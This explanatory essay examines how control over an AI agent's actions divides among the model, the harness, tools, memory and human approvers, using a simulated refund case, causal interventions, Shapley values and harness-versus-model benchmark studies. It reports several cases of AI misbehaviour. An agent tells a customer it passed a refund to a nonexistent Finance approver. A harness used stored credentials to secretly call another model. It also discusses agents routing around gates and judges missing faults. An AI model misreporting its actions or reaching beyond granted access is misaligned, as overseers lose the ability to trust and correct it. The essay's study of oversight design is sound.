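# What Controls an AI Agent's Actions: Locating Control Among Model, Harness, Tools and People

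## The parts of an AI agent and what it means to control an action

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, using software tools to look things up and change things. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. On its own, it only produces text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that it becomes part of an agent through tool calling, in which the model writes text in a prescribed format that names an action, and a surrounding program carries out the action.

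Engineers call that surrounding program the harness, or scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness and gives the harness six jobs. It converts raw signals from outside into a form the model can process, selects the model's input, runs the loop, translates the model's output into operations, stores state, and checks or blocks actions. Many agents also have persistent state, meaning notes, memory and instruction files that carry over between sessions. Operators are the people who set an agent's task, approve its actions or can stop it.

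Several parts of an agent contribute to each action, and it's often unclear which of them determined the result, partly because "control" has several meanings.

### A refund, step by step

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a run (one sequence of model decisions, tool calls and results) from a simulated online shop, with a second model playing the customer. The customer, Chen Silva, has received two tablets and wants to return the more expensive one and have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and Silva had paid with a gift card.

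The harness first assembles the model's input from the shop's policy, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The shop comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents. Its policy requires the agent to list the details of any return and get an explicit yes from the customer before changing the database. It also requires the agent to transfer a customer to human staff only when the request falls outside what the agent can do. Uddin and colleagues' harness adds a ledger to this input, listing every record the agent has looked up so far.

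The model then returns a message to the customer or a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a function and its arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The harness reads the call, runs the matching code, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call or the loop reaches a limit. The model never receives the code behind the shop's tools, only their descriptions and results. In Silva's case, the first calls look up the customer's ID, then the profile, then four orders.

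The agent then mistakenly says it will refund the $989.70 to the Mastercard and asks for confirmation, and the customer says yes. The model emits a call to the return function with the Mastercard as the destination, even though the policy is in its input. A gate, which is ordinary code in the harness, checks every database-changing call against a set of rules before the call runs. The Mastercard isn't in the order's payment history, so the gate blocks the call and sends the reason back to the model. The agent explains the problem to the customer, who reluctantly accepts a refund to the gift card. The model reissues the call with the gift card as the destination, and the tool runs.

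A harness with persistent memory would add another step, because the ledger in this design is not long-term memory. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests a change to a file, and the company running the agent uses its own application to carry out the request on storage it controls. Anthropic's example is a support desk whose memory folder holds a file of refund policies. Anthropic's software also adds a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions in the model's input) telling the model to view that folder before doing anything else. A note that Silva accepts gift-card refunds could therefore reach the model at the next contact, even if the note is wrong.

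In Silva's run, only the simulated customer gave approval, but other designs send some refunds to staff for approval. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a run in which a support agent authorized to refund up to $500 receives an $899 claim and opens a ticket for a billing administrator. Such approval checkpoints can be part of the harness, where, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they govern how far the agent can decide and act independently.

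### Who can change and read each part

| Part | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, by retraining. The shop can only choose another model or alter the input. | Nobody can simply read the reasons for an action off the weights, and users of a closed model never receive the weights. |
| Harness | Whoever builds the product, and the shop as far as the settings allow | The builder, and everyone else if the code is open |
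| Tools | Whoever runs the service behind them | Their owner. The model gets descriptions and results. |
| Persistent state | The model through its requests, the shop, sometimes users | Anyone with access to the storage |
| Human approval | The managers who decide what needs approval | The verdict is available if the harness logs it, the reasons only if someone writes them down. |

Either people or models can write persistent text. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people write instruction files and the model writes its own notes based on their corrections and preferences.

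In practice, outsiders can see little of how most agents work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, of which 23 are fully closed and seven publish the code of their framework or harness. Ten of the 30 give users a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning. Even the companies involved may not see the whole system. For example, when a business assembles an agent from templates in HubSpot's Breeze, HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

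### Four meanings of control

When people argue about who controls an agent's action, they may have any of these in mind:

1. Executing the action. In Silva's case the return function in the shop's own systems did this.
2. Deciding on it. The model chose the function, worked out which tablet was the expensive one and filled in the destination.
3. Being able to stop it. The gate in the harness did so once.
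4. Setting the options and goals. The people who wrote the policy and chose the tools had done most of this before Silva arrived, and Silva supplied the particular request.

That puts each of the four in a different place: a tool, the model, the harness, and people. Someone who says the AI controls refunds at this shop and someone who says humans do could both be right.

The four also overlap. The gate can only let a call through or reject it, not choose a tool or repair an argument. But Silva had just two payment methods on file, so once the gate had rejected the Mastercard, the gift card was the only destination left. Vetoing every option but one is close to making the decision, although Silva could still have kept the tablet.

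Control over which actions are available can matter more than any decision made later. In one support-desk task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks for a goodwill credit, but no connected tool can issue one. The model can't issue the credit whatever it decides, and the worst it can do is promise one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats agency and autonomy as separate design settings. An agent's agency shrinks if developers give it few tools, while its autonomy is the extent to which they design it to run without its user. An agent with only a calculator function and no supervision has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

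Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop mechanisms in 20 of the 30 products. Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

Deciding is the hardest of the four to pin down, because an agent can influence a decision without making a tool call. The 2026 essay *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a system with no power to act can still shape what people do by shaping their beliefs, options and priorities. A billing administrator who approves whatever the agent recommends has final approval but perhaps little other control over the decision.

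### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is the control that a design, document or law assigns to a part. Effective control is the difference the part makes to what the system does. One can test for effective control by intervention, changing only that part and seeing whether the action changes.

In their theory of how authority divides between bosses and subordinates, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Overload and urgency are among the factors that determine how much real authority a subordinate has. In the refund example, a supervisor with three hundred tickets in the queue might have the right to refuse any of them but no time to look. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in power grids, hospitals and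 other critical infrastructure, likewise concludes that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident, because opacity, speed and delegation make it harder to step in.

In Silva's run, the policy text had nominal control over where refunds go, but it didn't stop the model from requesting the wrong card. The gate looks like the part with effective control, but a single run can't establish that. If someone reran the case with the gate switched off and the money went to the Mastercard, the gate had made the difference; if the payment system rejected the card by itself, the gate was redundant. One can't assume that a payment system would reject the card. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk whose refund function pays out whether or not anyone has checked eligibility, and argues that a real payments interface would do the same. Often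 several parts each make some difference, and measuring how much each contributes takes many runs.

Sometimes control is purely nominal. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, larger refunds need an approval from Finance, but no such approval exists. Finance has a veto on paper, but an agent that tells the customer it has passed the request to Finance is making that up.

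### Two kinds of opacity

A part of an agent is opaque if an auditor cannot directly read its contents or its influence on actions.

Model weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. An engineer with full access could print every one without learning why the model picked the Mastercard.

A memory file has the opposite problem, because anyone can read it, but reading it doesn't show whether it affected an action. Suppose the file contains the line "be generous with long-standing customers", and the agent has just waived a fee for one. The line may have caused the waiver, or the model may have ignored it and waived the fee anyway. Deleting the line and rerunning the case might show which, though it would take several runs because a model's outputs vary.

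Chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts, is like the memory file in this respect. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that chain of thought can look more legible than it is, because the written reasons may be a plausible story rather than an account of the computation that produced the output.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Outsiders cannot read a closed harness, but its owner can, and a contract or a regulator could give outsiders access. Access alone would not be enough to understand the weights or learn what the memory file does.

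### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code fixes the path through model calls and tools, from agents in the stricter sense, in which the model directs its own process. A six-step script at Mohammadi's support desk is an extreme example of a fixed path. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies, all without a model choosing anything. A typical workflow would keep the fixed sequence but use a model within some steps, such as writing the reply. In Silva's run, the model chose each next step and the gate could only reject it.

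Many designs divide control between code and the model. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that ordinary code should drive execution, enforce the rules, and call the model only where a step needs reasoning. Even in this design, an open-ended job runs as a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, while the model makes the decision at each step.

A model can decide the outcome even when code chooses the next step. For example, a refund workflow might use a model to judge whether the customer is eligible and then branch on the answer, so the model determines who gets the money. Conversely, a model that runs freely but has only one tool, behind a strict gate, decides very little. The label is a good first guess about where control lies, but it can go out of date. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how training on tool use can move stopping rules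 and recovery habits from the harness into the model while the interface between them stays the same.

### Repairs aimed at the wrong part

The shop's refund policy was already correct and in the model's input when the refund went to the wrong card. Clearer wording could help a little to prevent more such refunds, or not at all.

Mohammadi measured a failure of this sort in a safeguard. The test set had 100 correct runs of the support desk and 300 with a single planted fault, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A model judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because its input was identical in both cases. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full run and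 told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The faults were artificial and the judge was a small model, so the step-checker's perfect score may not carry over to real agents. The reply-only judge's failure will carry over, because no judge can detect a difference it isn't shown. The step-checker also missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. For the skipped eligibility check, a refund function that won't pay until the check is on record is a simpler fix than any judge.

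## Measuring how much each part controls

The test for effective control is to change one part of an agent while leaving the rest alone. The more the action changes, the more that part controls it. Control comes in degrees because a model can respond differently to the same input. The test comes from manipulability theories of causation, which treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

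How much a part controls depends partly on the other parts. Suppose someone reran Chen Silva's refund case 100 times with the gate off, and the money went to the Mastercard in 30 of those runs. It never goes there with the gate on, so the gate's effect is 30 percentage points. If the shop then switched to a better model that never proposed the Mastercard, the gate would have no effect on this case, even though its code hadn't changed.

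### Intervening instead of watching

Logs of normal operation usually can't supply such numbers. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, show why. A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and chance. Three equations are enough for the end of Silva's case:

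1. The model's proposed destination depends on the conversation, the policy text and chance.
2. The gate's verdict is "pass" if the policy allows that destination and "block" if it doesn't.
3. The money goes to the proposed destination after a "pass" and stays put after a "block".

In the shop's logs, every refund with a "pass" went to a permitted destination, because the gate passes nothing else. Completed refunds alone therefore can't show whether the gate is necessary. An analyst who looked only at them would see no misdirected money and could conclude that it isn't. Finding out requires an intervention, do(verdict = pass), which replaces the second equation with the constant "pass" and keeps the other two. The money now goes to the Mastercard whenever the model proposes it.

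An intervention can also replace one equation with another, as when somebody swaps one model for another. Either way, the other parts keep their rules, but their outputs may change. If a tester sets the model's proposal to the gift card, the gate still runs the same check, and its verdict changes to "pass".

The change also has to affect the action only through the part under test. The philosopher James Woodward includes this condition in his definition of an intervention. It's easy to break. A tester might swap in a model that accepts only short inputs, so that the harness drops the refund policy to save space. The tester has then changed both the model and its instructions, and if refunds go wrong, can't tell which change was responsible.

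### Agents and other causes

Only some causes act for the sake of an outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition covers people, animals and firms as well as AI systems. A firm, for example, would charge different prices if it learned that its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

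The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody instead puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left once it has learned this over repeated trials.

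Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that needs no advance knowledge of who the agents are. Its variables are either events, such as which way the mouse goes, or mechanisms, which are the rules that govern events, such as the mouse's decision rule or how slippery the ice is.

1. Take two variables, hold all the others at set values, vary one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair.
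2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the connections downstream and test again. The mouse stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice once its position has no bearing on getting cheese, so its position is only a means. Nothing further depends on the cheese, and the mouse responds to it anyway, so the cheese is a goal. The mouse must also stop adapting once its own choice affects nothing. Otherwise it was changing for some other reason.
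3. Label as a decision whatever adapts for the sake of a goal, and group decisions with the goals they serve. Each group is an agent.

At the refund desk, a tester could change the return function so that it always issues store credit, regardless of the destination in the call, and note the change in the tool's description. A model that read the description might warn the customer, but the gate would keep checking the destination even though it no longer affected the refund. So the gate can control a refund without being an agent, and an audit that looked only for agents would miss it.

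Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on how much of its history one includes. If somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, the same way, because the training process adapts but the trained policy generally doesn't. A language model's weights are also fixed, but the model can read about a change in its input and act on it. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) call this contextual adaptation in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which bases its definition of agency on Kenton's.

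The algorithm is proven to give the right answer only when every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, but Silva's agent proposed the wrong card even though the refund policy was in its input. The algorithm also merges agents that share a goal, so it could treat a model and a supervisor who both wanted to follow the policy as a single decision-maker. The number of tests also grows fast as variables are added. Five on-off variables give 20 ordered pairs, each tested under eight settings of the other three variables, for a total of 160 comparisons. For most real systems, the algorithm is more useful as a thought experiment, which is one of the uses Kenton and colleagues suggest.

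The choice of variables can also change the answer. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an actor picks actions on the advice of a critic. A detailed model of the system contains two agents. The actor's objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's objective is to make its ratings match the actual reward. A model without the critic's variables contains a single agent, whose objective is the reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the frame of reference, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

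They are right that the answer depends on how the system is divided into parts, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for an audit. Kenton and colleagues advise including a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to change it. People at the shop can swap the model, switch off the gate or put a different supervisor on shift. "The AI" fails this test because it isn't clear what they would replace. Two auditors could still group the parts differently, for example by counting the model and its instructions as one part, and get different answers. They would be answering different questions, and anyone could check either answer by experiment.

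### Sharing out a joint effect

Suppose a support agent pays a refund that the policy forbids. The model had to propose it, a filter had to pass it and a supervisor had to approve it. Replacing any one of them with a careful substitute that wouldn't have done so would have prevented the refund. Testing one part at a time therefore gives each part full responsibility, counted as 1, and the total for a single refund is 3.

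That works for asking who could have prevented the refund, but not for dividing the responsibility. The usual method for dividing it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. You start with all three substitutes in place, switch in the real parts one at a time, and note how much each one changes the outcome. You do this for every possible order and average each part's changes. Three parts have six possible orders. The bad refund appears only when the last real part is switched in, and each part is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

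In general, for n parts, let v(S) be the outcome when the parts in the set S are real and the rest are substitutes. The Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

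*AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to an AI agent's tools, lists four conditions, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. The shares add up to the whole effect. Parts that contribute equally get equal shares. A part that never makes a difference gets zero. If the scores for two outcomes are added together, each part's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares for the two outcomes.

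Now suppose the substitute supervisor would also have approved the refund. Swapping supervisors then doesn't change the outcome in any combination, so the supervisor's share is 0, and the model and the filter get 1/2 each.

| | One at a time, substitute refuses | Shapley, substitute refuses | One at a time, substitute approves | Shapley, substitute approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
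| Filter | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The real supervisor did the same thing in both cases and only the comparison changed, so a share doesn't mean much unless the comparison is stated. A manager who wants to know whether this supervisor did the job properly should compare them with someone who reads the tickets. To learn whether it matters which of the current staff is on shift, the manager should instead use the colleague who would otherwise have been there.

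One-at-a-time tests can also miss control. Suppose the gate would block a refund to the Mastercard and the payment system would reject it too. Switching off either check alone still leaves the refund blocked, so each check scores 0. The refund goes through only if both are off. The Shapley value gives each check half the credit for stopping it.

Researchers have begun to compute these values for working agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model, using all 32 on-off combinations of five components. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Shapley values were 0.194 for tool use, 0.065 for reflection, 0.023 for reasoning, 0.015 for memory and −0.057 for planning. They add up to 0.24, the agent's accuracy with all five components switched on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, tool use again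 contributed the most and planning again lowered performance.

These averages can hide how much a component's effect depends on which others are switched on. With every component except planning switched on, the agent got 42% of the maths problems right. Adding planning cut this to 24%, a drop about three times as large as planning's Shapley value suggests. The test had only 100 problems, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

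These are also shares of accuracy, not control. A component that made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right would have no net effect on accuracy, even though it changed twenty answers. Measuring control over an action requires recording what the agent did, such as whether it issued the refund.

A part's share also depends on what replaces it. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaces an agent's default modules with alternatives instead of switching them off. A module's share measures how much better it is than the default, so a good module can get a small share if the default is also good. The number of combinations is another problem, because it doubles with each added part, and an agent with 20 tools has more than a million. *AgentSHAP* tests a sample of them, and other researchers have made similar estimates for the steps of a run.

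### Votes that can't change the result

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the same value to voting in 1954. In the literature that followed, the best-known example of a voter with a value of zero is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters had exactly 11. This was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg had no voting power despite holding 6% of the votes.

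*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this holds for only one of the Council's voting rules. When the Council voted without a Commission proposal, it needed 12 votes and the support of at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

Luxembourg also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If these three countries had decided their position by majority and then voted as a bloc, Luxembourg's Shapley share would have been 10% even under the 12-vote rule. Belgium's and the Netherlands' shares would each have fallen from 15% to 10%, while the big three would have kept 23.3% each.

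Like Luxembourg's vote, an approval step in an AI agent can have no effect on the result. Suppose a refund needs two approvals out of three, and two of the approvers are copies of the same model that always agree. The third approver, a person, can never change the result. Detecting this requires knowing how the approvers behave, because the rule alone gives all three equal power.

People with the power to decide may lack the information to use it. Aghion and Tirole model a boss with formal authority to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. The boss has probability E of learning enough to judge the projects, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed boss picks their own preferred project. An uninformed boss accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be worse and their interests partly overlap. The subordinate therefore has real authority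 in (1 − E)e of cases. If a supervisor has time to look properly into 10% of refunds and the AI agent has the facts in 90% of all refunds, the agent effectively decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of refunds, although the supervisor could overrule any of them.

Whether this is a problem depends on how far their interests overlap. In the model, the boss's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of getting informed

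where B is the profit from the boss's favourite project and α is the fraction of B that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If α is close to 1, rubber-stamping costs the boss little. If α is low, the boss loses most of B in every case where the subordinate decides. A shop that approves refunds unread is in effect betting that its agent's α is high.

In this theory, more checking has a drawback because human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if their boss is likely to overrule them. There is no obvious reason why a language model would respond the same way, so that part of the theory may not apply to language models.

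Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that a boss can't formally delegate decisions, because the boss can always overturn them. Likewise, a shop that lets an agent pay refunds of up to $500 unsupervised can lower the limit at any time. But the right to intervene has little effect on current refunds if nobody knows when to use it. A tester could measure how much the supervisor's approval matters by replacing it with automatic approval. In the example above, this could change the outcome only for the 10% of refunds that the supervisor looks into properly.

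### Does control have a location?

All of this assumes that control can be divided among a system's parts. Systems theory, the study of how wholes arise from the interactions of their parts, gives some reasons to doubt this. Miehling and colleagues argue that a whole system can have a kind of agency that comes from interactions among people, the environment and much simpler agents. They think researchers who focus only on the model underestimate both what such systems can do and their risks.

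*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) makes a related point about consciousness, using a story from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is, as if it were another building. Khadangi thinks people make a similar mistake when they talk about "the AI" as if a model, a database, some tools and an interface were a single thing with a mind. If so, perhaps it's also a mistake to ask which of these has control.

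Some theorists deny that there is any control to locate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a social system from outside. They argue that such a system follows its own internal logic and outsiders can only disturb it, so they recommend observing how it operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control, which is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what the word "control" means.

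Ryle's story is a better objection, but it works only against some questions. The visitor who can't find the University among the buildings could still find out which office rejected a student's application. Similarly, we can ask which part of an agent changed the destination of a refund without assuming that control as a whole has a location.

The objection does hold against the shares. When a bad refund happens only if the model, the filter and the supervisor all contribute, no experiment can show that a third of it is due to each. The equal split comes from a reasonable convention that parts which contribute equally get equal shares.

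If an experiment shows that replacing the filter prevents the refund, that result holds however the other causes interact. A part that makes no difference in any combination has no control over that action, whichever method we use to divide control among the other parts.

It is harder to measure how much each part controls when the parts change each other over time. Suppose a tester replaces the model for one refund and leaves the old model's notes in memory. The result shows how the new model acts with the old model's notes. If the tester replaces the model for a month, the new model writes its own notes, and later refunds reflect both the new model and the new notes. Both results are valid, but they can differ a lot, so a tester who reports only one should say which.

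### Levels of authority

Control engineers have to deal with similar interactions when they put AI in charge of machinery. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, sort AI controllers into five levels according to what they can change while running. Each level includes the powers of the ones below it. Their examples come from control engineering, but the levels also fit a refund desk:

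| Level | What the AI can change while running | At a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed policy | A script goes through the same six steps every time |
| 2 | Its own parameters and memory | It keeps notes on past cases and becomes more or less generous |
| 3 | Which of the available tools or strategies it uses | It chooses between a refund, an exchange and a transfer to staff |
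| 4 | How the components connect | It decides whether a case goes through a fraud check before payment |
| 5 | The objective | It switches from resolving complaints to keeping refunds low |

Eslami and Yu call this authority "agency". The six-step script has no agency, however long it runs unattended. Silva's agent was at about level 3. It chose which tools to call, but it couldn't remove the gate or rewrite the refund policy.

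Part of their analysis supports the systems theorists. A controller that both adjusts its own parameters and switches between strategies may be unstable, even if each mechanism is stable on its own, so testing the mechanisms separately can't establish that the whole system is safe. But one can still ask who or what can make the change in each row of the table.

The level also affects which tests are worth running. In Silva's case, an auditor could switch off the gate and count how many refunds were wrong. With a level 4 agent, the auditor would also have to check that cases still reach the gate, because the agent could route them around it. A level 5 agent could alter thousands of later refunds by changing the objective, without changing the model, the gate or the supervisor. A test that held the objective fixed would miss this effect, so the auditor would have to block the change in some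 runs, allow it in others, and track refunds long enough to see the difference.

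## Changing the model or the harness and comparing behaviour

The model and the harness are the parts of an agent that people can most easily replace whole. But a single swap can mislead, because a harness that helps one model may hinder another. Researchers therefore use a crossed design, running every model in every harness on the same tasks and repeating each combination several times.

### Splitting the variation

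Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score in a crossed design as a sum of five terms:

ȳ(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

The left side is the average score over all tasks for model m in harness h on repetition s, and μ is the average of all these scores. The model effect α(m) is the model's average minus μ, and β(h) is the same for the harness. The interaction γ(m, h) is positive when a model and a harness together score higher than μ plus their separate effects. The noise ε is the score on one repetition minus the pair's average.

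Squaring each term and adding up the squares over every score gives a sum of squares for the model (SS_M), the harness (SS_H), the interaction (SS_MH) and the noise (SS_E). These four add up to the total, SS_T. Wang and colleagues then define

harness share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

Suppose two models handle refund cases in two harnesses, and every repetition gives the same percentage of correct outcomes:

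| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 |

The overall average is 55. Model A averages 70 and model B averages 40, so the model effects are +15 and −15. The harnesses average 60 and 50, so their effects are +5 and −5. Adding the effects of model A and harness 1 to the overall average gives 75, but model A scores 80 in harness 1, so the interaction there is +5. The interaction is also 5 points, up or down, in the other three cells. The squared effects, summed over the four cells, are 900 for the model, 100 for the harness and 100 for the interaction. The harness share includes the interaction, so it is 200/1,100, or 18%.

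The harness share includes the whole interaction, although the interaction belongs just as much to the model. A model share defined the same way would be 91%, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%. Squaring also makes small effects look smaller. In this example, changing the model moves the average score by 30 points and changing the harness moves it by 10, a ratio of three to one, but the sums of squares have a ratio of nine to one.

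### Results on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each pairing of model and harness three times on each of 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs.

To make sure that only the harness changed, the researchers traced the network connections of one run of each harness before admitting it to the study. One candidate, Moltis, had picked up credentials stored on the machine and was getting its answers from a different model elsewhere. They excluded it because they would otherwise have attributed the other model's work to the harness.

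Their results differ a lot between types of task:

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Processing clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital administration in a web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
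| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness share averages 24% and ranges from 15% for calculations to 40% for long patient histories. A long patient history doesn't fit into the model's input all at once, so a lot depends on how the harness helps the model search the history and which parts it keeps.

On the calculation and history tasks, much of the harness's effect was on whether the agent answered at all. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

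### Why other studies get different shares

Some studies have found much larger harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent test results. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

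By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variance on its 642 programming tasks, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. The study tested three open-weight models in three harnesses.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Dan and colleagues break down the variance in single results, each recording whether one agent solved one task. Such a result depends heavily on luck and the task's difficulty, and the task, model and harness together leave 65% of the variance unexplained. Wang and colleagues average over tasks first, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the luck.

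To compare the two studies, we can set aside the task and the leftover variance in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The model, the harness and their interaction together explain the remaining 3.3% of the total, and the harness and interaction account for a fifth of that. In *MedicalHarness*, they account for about 30% once we leave out run-to-run noise. These shares are much closer than 0.3% and 24%.

The result also depends on which harnesses are compared. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the two harnesses were SWE-Agent, built for programming, and a general-purpose one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, all three were suited to programming. Two of the three models also solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. The gaps between their scores in their best and worst harnesses were 0.9 and 1.7 points, compared with 7.5 points for Inkling, the weaker third model.

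The large gaps also come from very few comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses leaderboard data in which SWE-bench Verified Mini has results for 24 models but only 26 pairs of a model and a harness, so almost no model ran in both harnesses. A 34-point gap on 50 tasks is 17 tasks, which is too many to put down to luck, but we can't infer the typical effect of changing the harness from a few such gaps.

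The choice of models can affect the result of such a comparison just as much. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 programming tasks. The average variance in a model's score across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance in scores across models within a harness. But they had picked three models with similar programming scores and three harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and error recovery, so a high ratio was likely from the start. They say that the ratio isn't universal.

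The same ratio is between 0.18 and 0.64 for the four types of medical task. The pass rates in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* give a ratio of about 0.22. Leaving out Inkling raises this to about 0.8, with the same harnesses and tasks.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, among comparable leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. This is plausible, partly because choosing comparable models makes the model's contribution small. Their evidence that the harness changes which model performs better is weaker. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one attempt out of 200.

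Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of rankings, meaning how well a ranking would hold up if the evaluation were repeated with other tasks and harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For rankings of complete agents, meaning a model in a particular harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on nine benchmarks. For rankings of the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because running more tasks in the same harness repeats whatever advantage that harness gives to some models. Adding harnesses is therefore a better way to learn about the model than adding tasks.

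### Same score, different behaviour

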